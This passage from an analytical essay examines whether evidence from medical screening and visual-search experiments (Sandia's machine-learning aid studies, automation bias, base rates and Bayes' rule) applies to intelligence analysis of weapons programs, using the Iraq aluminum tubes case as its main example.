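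This is a good defense of the comparison with medicine, but it doesn't justify applying evidence from mammography. Breast screening looks for a well-studied disease in women who cooperate, and a biopsy can usually show whether they have it. Research on how doctors diagnose rare diseases would probably be a closer match for weapons analysis. There is much less evidence on how machines help with such diagnoses, and Sánchez found only one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis.

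### Evidence that fits every explanation

Diagnosticity is Heuer's term for how much a piece of evidence helps an analyst decide which of several hypotheses is more likely. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help at all. A high temperature, for example, is a good sign that a patient is ill, but it does little to help a doctor identify the illness because so many illnesses cause it.

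Dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military uses, is often weak evidence of a weapons program because legitimate buyers need it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of secret biological weapons programs buy a large fermenter and 90% of vaccine makers do too. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the program exists than if it does not, which here is 95 divided by 90, or about 1.06. An analyst who had thought a weapons program and a vaccine plant equally likely should now put the chance of a weapons program at 51%. Five independent signs of the same strength would raise it only to 57%, although a file with five suspicious purchases looks much more incriminating than that. A single sign that 30% of weapons programs show, but only 1% of vaccine makers, would raise it from 50% to 97%.

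The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) gives a real example. In December 2000, US agencies reported that Iraq seemed to be running a new castor oil plant. Castor oil has civilian uses, but the leftover bean pulp can be used to make ricin, a poison. The agencies admitted they could not tell whether Iraq was using this plant, or any of its many vaccine, drug and pesticide plants, to make weapons.

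In Heuer's experience, however, most analysts pick the first explanation that seems good enough and then sort the evidence by whether it supports that explanation. Heuer illustrates this habit with an experiment by the psychologist P. C. Wason. People saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sequences and asking whether these fit. Someone who suspected "rising even numbers" might try 8, 10, 14. A "yes" could not prove the suspicion, because that sequence also fits "any rising numbers". Asking about odd numbers could have disproved it, but participants generally tried to confirm their guesses.

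Participants in a search experiment have little opportunity to make this mistake, because the experimenter supplies both hypotheses.

### Iraq's aluminum tubes

Probably the best-documented mistake of this kind in weapons analysis concerns aluminum tubes that Iraq tried to buy in 2001 and 2002. The Senate inquiry examined it, as did a presidential commission, the WMD Commission, in its 2005 *Case Study* on Iraq.

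In March 2001, US agencies learned that Iraq was looking for 60,000 tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminum alloy. Each was to be 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick. Authorities abroad seized a shipment that June, so analysts had samples to examine. The CIA thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely casings for small artillery rockets.

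The CIA's explanation prevailed in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, which set out the joint view of the US intelligence agencies. It reported that most of them saw the tubes as "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS, 2003), officials had already told the public about the tubes in September, speaking as if nobody disagreed. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons programs, concluded that rockets best explained the purchases. It found no evidence that Iraq had wanted the tubes for centrifuges.

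The Energy Department had dissented almost from the start. Its analysts pointed out that the tubes were about half the diameter of the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, and that their walls were more than three times as thick as those of known aluminum rotors. Iraq would have had to develop a centrifuge from scratch and would have needed more than 10,000 of them to make enough uranium for one weapon a year. By May 2001, the department had also found that rockets were a better explanation. Iraq already made an 81-mm rocket, the Nasser 81, and in 1996 had declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency that rocket's tubes, which had the same alloy and dimensions as the new ones. The agency's experts also came to believe that the new tubes were for rockets.

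The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy Department about the tubes. It was also the only agency to reject the Estimate's wider conclusion, because it did not think Iraq's known activities amounted to a compelling case for a revived nuclear program.

The table shows how some of the evidence fits the two explanations. The first three signs impressed the CIA, but they don't distinguish centrifuges from rockets well, while the last four are much better at it.

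| Sign | If Iraq wanted centrifuges | If Iraq wanted rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases through front companies | Expected | Expected |
| Tubes strong enough to spin fast | Expected | Likely, because many rockets use this alloy |
| Very tight tolerances | Plausible, but looser than in Iraq's earlier centrifuges | Plausible, if engineers wanted more accurate rockets |
| Same alloy and size as Iraq's rocket tubes | A strange coincidence | Expected |
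| Anodized (corrosion-resistant) surface | Unnecessary and possibly a nuisance | Useful, because Iraq stored tubes outdoors |
| Internal pressure tests | Unusual | Normal |
| No known orders for the other centrifuge parts | Surprising | Expected |

Iraq had to hide these purchases in either case, because United Nations sanctions barred it from importing military goods. According to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, engineers outside the CIA explained the tight tolerances by arguing that unskilled rocket makers would try to copy a foreign design as exactly as they could. The Estimate also treated a price of up to $17.50 per tube as a sign that the purchase had high priority, but a US manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for similar tubes without the tight tolerances.

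The CIA mostly compared the seized tubes with centrifuges. A chart in the Estimate gave the dimensions of three centrifuge rotors but left out those of Iraq's rocket tubes, which matched the seized tubes exactly. The seized tubes had close to the inner diameter of one rotor and about the length of another. CIA analysts could not tell the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence which of these centrifuge designs they expected Iraq to build.

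The agency also paid contractors to spin the tubes. A success had little diagnostic value, since every agency already agreed that the tubes could serve as rotors. Only a failure could have changed much, and the Energy Department thought the results were close to a failure. In 31 tests, only one sample reached 90,000 revolutions per minute, the speed a working centrifuge would need, without visible damage, and it ran for 65 minutes. Others deformed or failed at speeds only slightly higher. The department said that a rotor needs a reserve of about 20% to run for years.

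In early September 2002, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket from which Iraq had copied its own. The WMD Commission reports that the CIA refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. A CIA analyst told the Senate inquiry about two unsuccessful requests for information on that rocket. On the commission's account, the CIA ended its search too early because it thought it had found the target. Screeners often stop too early as well, but they do so because they expect to find nothing.

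Its analysts also seem to have used a lax criterion, whereas screeners usually use a strict one. The commission found that analysts working on Iraq had come to require evidence that it did *not* have banned weapons. Some dismissed Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story, after which hardly anything Iraq said could count against the centrifuge explanation.

The same mechanism may still be at work in both cases. In 1991, the agencies discovered that Iraq's nuclear program was far larger than any of them had thought, and they feared being surprised again. Someone who thinks that a target is likely and that missing it would be very harmful has good reason to accept weaker evidence. If that explains the lenient criterion, an analyst's criterion depends on how likely a program seems in the country at hand, which may have little to do with how rare such programs are worldwide.

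The Energy Department made a similar mistake despite its expertise in centrifuges. It rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, partly because Iraq was trying to buy magnets and balancing machines. These are also dual-use goods, and the department conceded that it had no evidence that the magnets were for nuclear work. One of its analysts later told the commission that the department had not wanted to say, just before a war, that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its program. Participants in search experiments don't have to weigh that kind of consideration.

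### Finding an object and judging its purpose

The agencies knew the tubes' alloy, dimensions and buyer but misjudged their purpose. This fits the view that the hardest part of weapons analysis is nothing like screening. It is only one case, however, and governments hold inquiries into famous failures, so we can't use it to estimate how often analysts misjudge an object compared with how often they overlook one.

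Whether the tubes were a false alarm depends on what the agencies were looking for. Tubes of this alloy more than 75 mm across were on an international control list, and Iraq had no right to import them for any purpose. The tubes were therefore a hit for an official checking orders for forbidden goods, but a false alarm for one looking for nuclear weapons programs. A software company could report excellent sensitivity and specificity for controlled goods, and an agency would still not know how well the product detects weapons programs.

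Much of the work that agencies want to give to machines is searching for objects, such as new buildings in satellite images or controlled items among thousands of orders. This search is a screening task, even if the judgment that follows is not, so findings from mammography and baggage screening about rare targets, unmarked images and ignored alarms may well apply to it.

Agencies do fail at this earlier stage. In November 1990, US analysts had not detected a coordinated nuclear weapons program in Iraq and thought Iraq would probably not have a weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they learned that it had been much closer. Iraq had hidden much of the program, so a more careful search might not have found it. Even when a search succeeds, analysts may learn little from what they find. Around 2000, satellite images showed construction at a possible nuclear site in Iraq, but analysts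 could tell little about its purpose from the images.

Judging purpose is also sometimes less mysterious than the doubters suggest. The WMD Commission called the question about the tubes largely technical, with facts that analysts knew or could have found out. Comparing the tubes with a catalog of the world's rockets would have done much to answer it. Software could make that comparison in seconds if someone had put Iraq's rocket, the Nasser 81, in the catalog and thought to check the tubes against rockets. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, might have made the comparison by hand, but its two main rocket analysts said they did not know the Nasser 81's dimensions.

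Sometimes an agency can even order something like a biopsy. When international inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, they found 13,000 finished rockets and many old tubes that had corroded outdoors. They also found documents linking each change in the tolerances to a request to suppliers. In March 2003, before the invasion, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of any use for the tubes other than rockets. The CIA had still not changed its assessment when the war began.

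Research on how people take advice may also apply to the later judgment. The Army center had told the CIA that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which made CIA analysts more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. The CIA then gave its data and the Army's opinion to a team of contractors, who wrote a report supporting the CIA a day later without consulting the Energy Department. Wrong suggestions misled the physicians in Sánchez's review in much the same way.

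Software could become another such adviser if its labels name a purpose. An analyst who sees only an outline around a new building has to work out what the building is for, but one who sees the label "probable centrifuge plant" has already been given an answer. In July 2001, the CIA wrote that the tubes matched a centrifuge design from the 1950s. The tubes were actually more than twice as long and had much thicker walls, but the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency repeated the claim for a year and a half.

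## The view that transfer must be tested task by task

To find out whether findings from other fields transfer, some researchers would test analysts with the tools they will use. Speed (2015) argued for this in *Visual search in operational environments* while at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons and other national security problems. Most theories of visual search came from studies of novices doing simple laboratory tasks, and Speed considered it unknown whether the findings held for national security work. Studies of radiologists might not help much either, because radiologists know what normal anatomy looks like and nobody deliberately hides a tumor from them.

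Sandia has since run a series of experiments on nuclear safeguards, which are the nearest thing to direct evidence on weapons analysts. *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (Divis, Howell and colleagues, 2022) compared a safeguards task with an ordinary search task, both with simulated machine help. The help affected people differently in the two tasks. Divis and colleagues therefore advise testing an aid in the setting where people will use it, especially if the target is ill-defined, as a secret weapons laboratory is.

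### Letters and cooling towers

For the ordinary task, Sandia used a search for a T among Ls, much like the one in Kunar's experiments. Each image shows ten gray letters on a cloudy background, some on their side or upside down. Only a true T has an exactly centered crossbar.

The safeguards task uses photographs of real structures. The target is a hyperboloid cooling tower, which has the narrow-waisted shape that many people associate with nuclear power. Other things in the photographs include smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam from an unseen source. According to Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, the two tasks stand in for work such as analyzing satellite images and pictures from public sources.

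In both tasks, the aid was a box around the supposed target. The researchers placed the boxes themselves instead of using software, so that they could control how often the aid was wrong and in what way. The aid could box a harmless shape in an image without a target (a false alarm), leave a target without a box (a miss), or box a harmless shape while the target was somewhere else in the image.

Most participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. For the cooling towers, Sandia also recruited what Gastelum and colleagues call "a small number" of its own experts on the nuclear fuel cycle.

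A cooling tower is an imperfect substitute for a weapons site, since many coal plants have the same towers and plenty of reactors don't. In *Deep Learning Models are Only As Good as Their Users*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2020) separate three questions: how well software finds a sign, how well the sign indicates the event that matters, and how well the user interprets the software's output. The experiments with boxes address only the last question.

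### Gains from a poor aid

Without help, participants judged 79% of the letter images correctly. They found 72% of the targets and cleared 90% of the images that had none. They did better with boxes, even when the aid was right on only half of the images. Gastelum and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for reasonable performance and not hold a tool back for small improvements.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five letter experiments with 1,435 participants, not counting about 200 excluded for careless answers. In the first experiment, participants had no aid and scored 80%. In the second, participants' accuracy rose from 87% to 97% as the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 95%.

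This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the worst aid. In the first experiment, more than a third of the workers clicked more or less at random, so for the second the researchers recruited only workers with Mechanical Turk's "master" rating. Better participants may account for part of the gain from 80% to 87%. The later experiments went back to ordinary workers. With an aid that was right 70% of the time, they scored between 80%, which was no better than working alone, and 91%, depending on the condition.

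A poor aid can help with letters, probably because people can check the letter inside the box at a glance. When checking takes longer, as with a label that names a building's purpose, an aid that is right half the time might create more work than it saves.

The aid did harm when it missed a target. Unaided participants in the 2024 paper found 74% of the Ts. In the second experiment, participants found 66% of the Ts that the aid had left unboxed when the aid was right on 70% of images, and 52% when it was right on 90%. These participants were the better workers, and ordinary workers found between 19% and 51%, depending on the condition. The 2022 paper similarly reports that participants "failed to find many (often more than half)" of the targets that the aid had not marked correctly.

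### Whether a better aid makes people careless

Gastelum and colleagues also concluded that people notice fewer of an aid's errors as the aid gets better. The fuller results from Matzen and colleagues support this less clearly. In the second experiment, participants accepted more false alarms when the aid was right 95% of the time than when it was right 50% of the time. In the third, where some participants had an aid that made only one kind of error, the same tendency was not statistically significant. In the fifth, people caught more false alarms with the better aids. Many of these results are noisy because they are based on only four false alarms per person.

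The averages also hide large differences between people. Some participants in the third experiment had an aid whose only errors were false alarms. Most of them rejected nearly all of the false boxes, but five of about 30 accepted nearly all of them when the aid was right 70% of the time, as did 11 of about 30 when it was right 90% of the time. If analysts differ this much, an agency might gain more from finding out which of them check the software's output than from improving the software.

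A better aid can also leave fewer errors overall, even if people check it less. In the second experiment, the 70% aid left 12 targets per person unboxed, and participants overlooked about four of them. The 90% aid left four unboxed, and participants overlooked about two.

Among participants whose aid was right half the time, those who guessed its accuracy correctly were right on 85% of the images where the aid was wrong. Those who overestimated its accuracy were right on 67%. The overestimates may be a result of careless checking and not its cause, since people who overlook errors will naturally think there are few of them. The result therefore doesn't establish that agencies should tell analysts how accurate their software is.

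### Instructions that work and instructions that don't

In the fourth and fifth experiments, Matzen and colleagues tried to make people catch more errors by adding one screen of instructions. Some participants read that images without a T were the most important, some read that images with a T were the most important, and some read that all images were important. Others read a warning to look out for the machine's missed targets, for its false alarms, or for any errors. The table shows how many of the targets without a box each group found.

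| Instruction | Aid right on 70% | Aid right on 80% | Aid right on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images are important | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| Images with a T are most important | 28% | 29% | 35% |
| Images without a T are most important | 51% | 36% | 38% |
| Look out for any machine error | 35% | 35% | 41% |
| Look out for false alarms | 19% | 31% | 38% |
| Look out for missed targets | 30% | 31% | 32% |

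Warning people about missed targets did not help them find those targets. Telling them that the images without a T mattered most worked better, apparently because they then searched the images without a box to make sure nothing was there. A general warning about machine errors also worked better than a request to do well on all images.

The researchers had expected the warning about missed targets to work. If the people who designed the task can't predict which instruction will help, the head of an intelligence unit probably can't either. "Make sure that the sites we clear really are clear" may work better than "watch for sites that the software misses", but analysts who already worry about missed sites might ignore both. Instructions are worth testing because they are easy to change and their effects seem hard to predict. Even with the best instruction, participants missed at least about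 half of the unmarked targets.

The mix of errors also mattered. In the third experiment, with an aid that was right 90% of the time, people caught 89% of the false alarms when false alarms made up two thirds of its errors, and 50% when they made up one third. In the first case, they also tended to find more of the targets the aid missed, but the difference was not significant. Seeing some obvious mistakes may keep people alert, which would fit Sandia's advice to set software to err toward false alarms. Whether that advice suits weapons analysts depends on how rare the targets are.

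### Novices and experts

In the cooling-tower task, the aid was right 80% of the time. The online workers, whom Gastelum and colleagues call novices, gained the most from correct boxes. When the output was wrong, they made more mistakes than they did with no aid. Experts also gained from correct output, but they were about as accurate with wrong output as with no aid.

False alarms did little harm with letters but real harm with cooling towers. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, a presentation by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2021), shows that a false box lowered accuracy in the letter task only when the aid was almost always right. In the cooling tower task, a false box lowered accuracy even when the aid was right 80% of the time. Everyone can recognize an L, but someone unsure what a hyperboloid tower looks like may well defer to the machine. Sandia's final report on the project, *Assessing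 Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, adds that novices relied on the aid more than experts did for the hardest pictures.

This is Sandia's best evidence that a finding can change from one task to the next. However, the final report also found that when experts did the cooling-tower task, the results had similar implications to those of the letter task. Someone who believes that search errors are the same everywhere could fairly reply that the letter task had predicted the experts' behavior quite well. The important factor seems to have been whether people could check the output themselves, and researchers can often judge that without a new experiment.

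The reassuring result about experts is weak because it comes from a few people at one laboratory, too few to rule out moderate harm. Recognizing a cooling tower is also probably not much harder for a nuclear engineer than recognizing the letter T. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had to make a harder judgment, and wrong advice seems to have misled even the very experienced ones. Gastelum and colleagues themselves expect safeguards experts to behave more like novices when assessing unfamiliar technology.

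Wrong output did worsen experts' performance in another Sandia study. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) had 14 specialists who review documents for classified information read 24 paragraphs about a weapon system. Half of the paragraphs came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none. Correct suggestions made the reviewers better at telling classified from unclassified text, and wrong ones made them worse.

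The most harmful suggestion was a wrong "unclassified" that came with a score, a list of terms and highlighted words. It lowered the reviewers' accuracy on classified paragraphs by 25% compared with no suggestion. The same wrong verdict without these explanations did not significantly lower accuracy. Developers often add explanations to help users catch more errors, but here the explanations seem to have made the errors more convincing.

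In a second experiment, seven reviewers worked through whole documents of up to 113 pages. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents and cut their time by 42%. Wrong suggestions made no clear difference, but the margin of error ran from 85% worse to 113% better, so the experiment can't rule out a large harm. Reviewers who accepted a wrong "unclassified" suggestion were more confident than those who correctly rejected it. A supervisor who uses an analyst's stated confidence to decide which judgments to check might therefore check the wrong ones.

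Reviewing technical documents is closer to weapons analysis than looking for a T is. But the reviewers had a written guide that lists what is classified, and no such guide exists for deciding whether a fermenter belongs to a weapons program.

Expertise may also be narrow. *Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition* (Matzen, Haass and colleagues, 2015) compared eight professional analysts of radar images with eight novices and eight people, mostly radar engineers, who worked with such images but didn't search them for a living. Radar images look a bit like black-and-white photographs, but people need long training to read them. The test used 20 pairs of radar images, half of which contained a target of the kind the analysts look for at work.

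| Group | Radar images judged correctly | Time per radar pair | Letter images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 74% | 9.5 seconds | 83% |
| Experienced non-analysts | 70% | 14.5 seconds | 85% |
| Novices | 57% | 22.4 seconds | 83% |

The analysts were about as accurate as the other participants at the letter task, although they were faster at that task too. They also got about a quarter of the radar images wrong, even though they had no software to mislead them and half of the images contained targets. This is one small study, but there are few published figures on how well such analysts work unaided. People who search ordinary satellite photographs, which look more familiar than radar images, also overlook many objects, particularly small or blurred ones.

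### Nine thousand people and an airplane

The largest experiment on a national security task, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an airplane in a picture, with some or all of its features hidden, belonged to their own military or to an adversary's. Most then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and others that it was still being tested and trained.

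People changed their answer 23% of the time. They followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested AI, but they followed the AI more often if the adviser was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted that people who know a little about AI would rely on it most, because they know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. The results fit this prediction. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most.

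Changing an answer does not always show automation bias, though, since it is sensible to change a wrong answer after good advice. The participants had good reason to want advice, because in the practice rounds, with clear pictures and no time limit, they identified an average of 2.65 planes out of five, hardly better than tossing a coin. The upper end of the curve also depends on few people, as only 25 participants got full marks on the two questions that tested their knowledge of AI.

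Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for the people who would identify aircraft on the job, because fairly junior military personnel do that work. That may be true of aircraft, but it is a poor assumption for weapons analysts, given how differently novices and specialists performed with cooling towers and radar images. The survey is more useful as a warning about how agencies introduce their tools. A single sentence about testing changed how often people took the advice, and analysts will usually hear much more than that about new software before they first use it.

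### Rare targets and real software

In the letter experiments that Matzen and colleagues published in 2024, 60% of the images contained a T (two thirds in the third experiment). Real targets are far rarer in weapons analysts' work, and the experiments do not show what happens when targets are rare overall.

They do contain a milder form of the same problem. We can calculate from the numbers of images in the second experiment that 42% of the images without a box contained the target, a T, when the aid was right half the time, 17% when it was right 80% of the time, and 4% when it was right 95% of the time. As with Kunar's mammograms, a better aid gave people less reason to search the images it had left unmarked.

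Another group at Sandia did make targets rare. In *Characterizing Human Performance*, Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021) had each participant search 1,000 images of letters. A T appeared in 500, 100 or 10 of the images, or only in the last one. Detection overall followed the expected pattern, but the results for the last image surprised the group. The researchers then simulated a guarded facility where animals and bad weather kept setting off the alarms, and participants watched video to determine whether an alarm was a real attack.

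The second experiment comes closer to an analyst's work with software, because people had to judge a long series of mostly false alarms. But Speed and colleagues could recruit only from Sandia's general staff, not the security professionals they wanted. They had 12 participants, and the attackers were too easy to spot. The participants still seemed to become more reluctant to report an attack when attacks were rare, as the low-prevalence effect would predict, but 12 people are too few to establish this.

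The simulated boxes are another limitation. Real software is more likely to fail on images that are blurred, cluttered or unusual, and people find many of the same images difficult. In the letter experiments, the researchers matched the images so that the aid's errors did not fall on harder images. This was right for comparing kinds of error, but people who use real software would probably find even fewer of the targets it misses.

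Other features of the experiments may have made participants do worse than analysts would. Participants earned two dollars, got no feedback, and lost nothing if they were wrong, whereas analysts have more reason to be careful. But the task may also have been easier than an analyst's, because every image had a right answer and nobody had arranged the letters to deceive anyone.

### How much testing is possible

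Supporters of testing have to say what a good test would be. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports researchers' recommendation that organizations test algorithms together with the people who use them, and see how those people respond when the technology performs well, moderately and badly. Sandia's experiments with aids of different accuracy roughly follow this plan.

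Asking users whether a tool helps them is not enough. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary by researchers who study such tools, cites a study by the AI evaluator METR in which software developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. AI tools have improved enormously since then and may well save time now, but analysts could still misjudge whether a tool helps them.

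Tests also go out of date. Sandia's boxes imitate software that marks objects in pictures, but an analyst may now want a language model to summarize a file or suggest what a building is for. None of these experiments included a language model. The closest is the study of document reviewers, and its finding about explanations is worrying because a language model can produce a fluent explanation even for a wrong answer.

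The amount of work a test requires depends mostly on how long each case takes. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a tool raises the share of missed targets from 30% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, it needs about 350 targets judged with the tool and 350 without it. If 1% of cases contain a target, each group needs 35,000 cases. The radar analysts took about ten seconds for a pair of images. At that speed, each group would need about 100 hours of searching, which twenty analysts could finish in a day. But if each case is a file that takes a day to assess, each group would need about 150 years of work.

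Agencies could therefore test how analysts search images with software, and they have little excuse not to. They can't test the later judgments in the same way. They could make targets common in the test, as Sandia did, but then they would not learn what happens when targets are rare. Otherwise they have to rely on findings from other tasks and decide without a test which tasks are similar enough.

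## How rare weapons programs are, and what an alarm then means

Where agencies can't test their analysts on rare targets, they can still calculate how rarity affects the chance that an alarm is correct. To do this, they need the software's sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate. Researchers know all three fairly well for mammography, but nobody knows the base rate of weapons sites, and it isn't obvious what to count.

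### From an alarm to a probability

Bayes' rule combines the three numbers into the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula, which in words is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The part before the division sign is the share of all cases that are hits. The part after it adds the false alarms.

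*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5% for breast screening with AI support in the Swedish MASAI trial. At those rates, if 600 of 100,000 women have cancer, screening flags 483 of them. It also flags 1.5% of the 99,400 women without cancer, or 1,491, so about one alarm in four is real.

Suppose equally accurate software searches 100,000 facilities for weapons sites. The weapons figures in the table are only illustrations, because nobody has measured how accurately software detects weapons sites and the base rates are invented.

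| Targets per 100,000 cases | Hits | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (breast cancer) | 483 | 1,491 | 24% |
| 100 (weapons sites) | 80.5 | 1,499 | 5% |
| 10 (weapons sites) | 8 | 1,500 | 0.5% |
| 1 (weapons site) | 0.8 | 1,500 | 0.05% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row, because nearly all cases in every row are harmless. At 10 sites per 100,000, analysts would have to look into about 187 alarms for each real site.

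Real screening results are close to the 24% in the first row. In an early analysis of the Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, clinics recalled 22 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and found cancer in 6.1 of them, or 28%. This share is slightly higher mainly because cancer was more common in the trial, at about 800 per 100,000. In the German program, only 15% of recalled women had cancer. Its radiologists recalled about 3.6% of healthy women, more than twice the Swedish share.

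When targets are very rare, better specificity helps much more than better sensitivity. If 10 in every 100,000 facilities were weapons sites, software that found every site would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.5% to 0.7%. Software that still found 80.5% of the sites, but wrongly flagged one harmless facility in 1,000 instead of 15, would raise that share to 7%.

An alarm that is probably false can still be good evidence. The likelihood ratio of an alarm in this example is 80.5 divided by 1.5, or about 54, so an alarm raises the chance of a weapons site from 0.01% to 0.5%. A second independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 22%, and a third to 94%. But signs from one building are rarely independent. A large vaccine plant has fences and vents and also buys growth media, so an analyst who finds all of these may have learned little beyond the plant's size.

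### What the number of alarms can reveal

An agency might hope to work backward from the number of alarms to the number of weapons sites. Epidemiologists do something similar when they estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. They often use the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive by solving the equation for the alarm rate:

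Base rate = (alarm rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If there were no weapons sites, the software in the example would flag 1.5% of facilities. With 10 sites per 100,000 facilities, it would flag 1.508%, a difference of eight alarms. It would also flag 1.508% with no weapons sites if its true specificity were 98.492% instead of 98.5%.

Nobody knows a specificity that precisely. Gommers and colleagues had about 53,000 women in each group, and their margin of error still put specificity anywhere from 98.4% to 98.6%. With an alarm rate of 1.508%, the low end of that range gives an estimate of about minus 120 weapons sites per 100,000 facilities, and the high end gives about plus 140. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) point out in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that negative estimates are a familiar problem with this method.

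Random variation would hide the difference even if the agency knew the specificity exactly. Among 100,000 harmless facilities, the number of false alarms could easily be 75 higher or lower than expected. To detect eight extra alarms per 100,000, the agency would have to screen about nine million facilities. It would also need about nine million facilities known to be innocent to measure the specificity precisely enough.

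Epidemiologists faced this problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In a survey of Santa Clara County, California, 50 people tested positive for antibodies, about 1.5% of those tested. The test had a false-positive rate of about 0.5%, so most of the 50 had apparently been infected. But that rate was based on only two false positives among samples known to be negative. According to *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020), the results were compatible with no infections at all if the true false-positive rate was high enough. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) similarly found that the probability distribution for prevalence had a second peak at zero. Because the usual margins of error can be unreliable when a disease is rare, the survey's lead author later helped to develop a better method, described in *Exact Inference for Disease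 Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020).

*Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* favored an estimate above zero, partly because it was common sense that somebody in a county of about two million people had been infected. An agency studying one country can't use this argument, because most countries probably have no secret weapons sites.

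A small set of known cases makes the estimate much less precise. Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% of whom tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out zero either. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which another study had measured on just 32 people without HIV. Measuring specificity on 32 suspicious-looking sites confirmed as innocent could leave an agency's estimate similarly uncertain, even though the agency might consider that a good collection.

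Comparing the number of alarms in two countries can be misleading, because specificity may differ between them. Software that reacts to fences and vents would raise more false alarms in a country with more vaccine plants. If specificity were 98.5% in one country and 98.4% in the other because of these plants, an agency that assumed 98.5% for both would overestimate the second country's weapons sites by about 127 per 100,000 facilities.

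### States, facilities, shipments and papers

All these calculations assume a list of facilities, but analysts also screen states, shipments and scientific papers. Each is a possible reference class, the group of cases in which analysts count targets, and the same weapons program gives a different base rate in each.

The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), apparently the latest edition of an annual report, provides a rough figure for states. By the end of 2024, 186 states had joined the Biological Weapons Convention. The report assesses that two of them, North Korea and Russia, have offensive biological weapons programs, and raises concerns about China and Iran. Two in 186 is about 1.1%, so by this count weapons programs are more common among states than breast cancer is among women screened for it.

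Weapons sites are much rarer among facilities than weapons programs are among states, even in a country that has a program. The report mentions historical information that China once produced biological weapons at two facilities, in Beijing and Lingbao. Suppose a country with two such sites has 20,000 breweries, vaccine plants, laboratories and other places that can grow microbes (the 20,000 is an invented figure). The base rate of weapons sites among those facilities would be 10 per 100,000, about a hundredth of the rate for states.

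A base rate for shipments would be less stable. One program might place hundreds of orders among millions of harmless ones, and another might buy everything at home. A program's orders are also connected, so once officials have identified a buyer, they no longer have to search for that buyer's next order among all the others.

With papers, it's hard even to define a target. The State Department is concerned about Chinese military research on marine toxins, some of which has legitimate medical uses. If a target is any paper that could help someone make a weapon, there are probably many, but if it has to be one that members of a weapons program wrote as part of their work, there may be almost none, since they have good reason not to publish.

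The figure for states is a judgment rather than a count, although it looks the most reliable of these. The State Department defines a biological weapons program as a "leadership-approved effort" to acquire, develop or keep agents for possible use as weapons, so whether a program exists depends partly on what a country's leaders have approved. The department does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered researchers to keep a weapons option open, and it has difficulty telling some of Iran's permitted research from prohibited work. It uses the term "violation" when the US government has reached a conclusion and "concern" when it has not. Some findings appear only in secret annexes.

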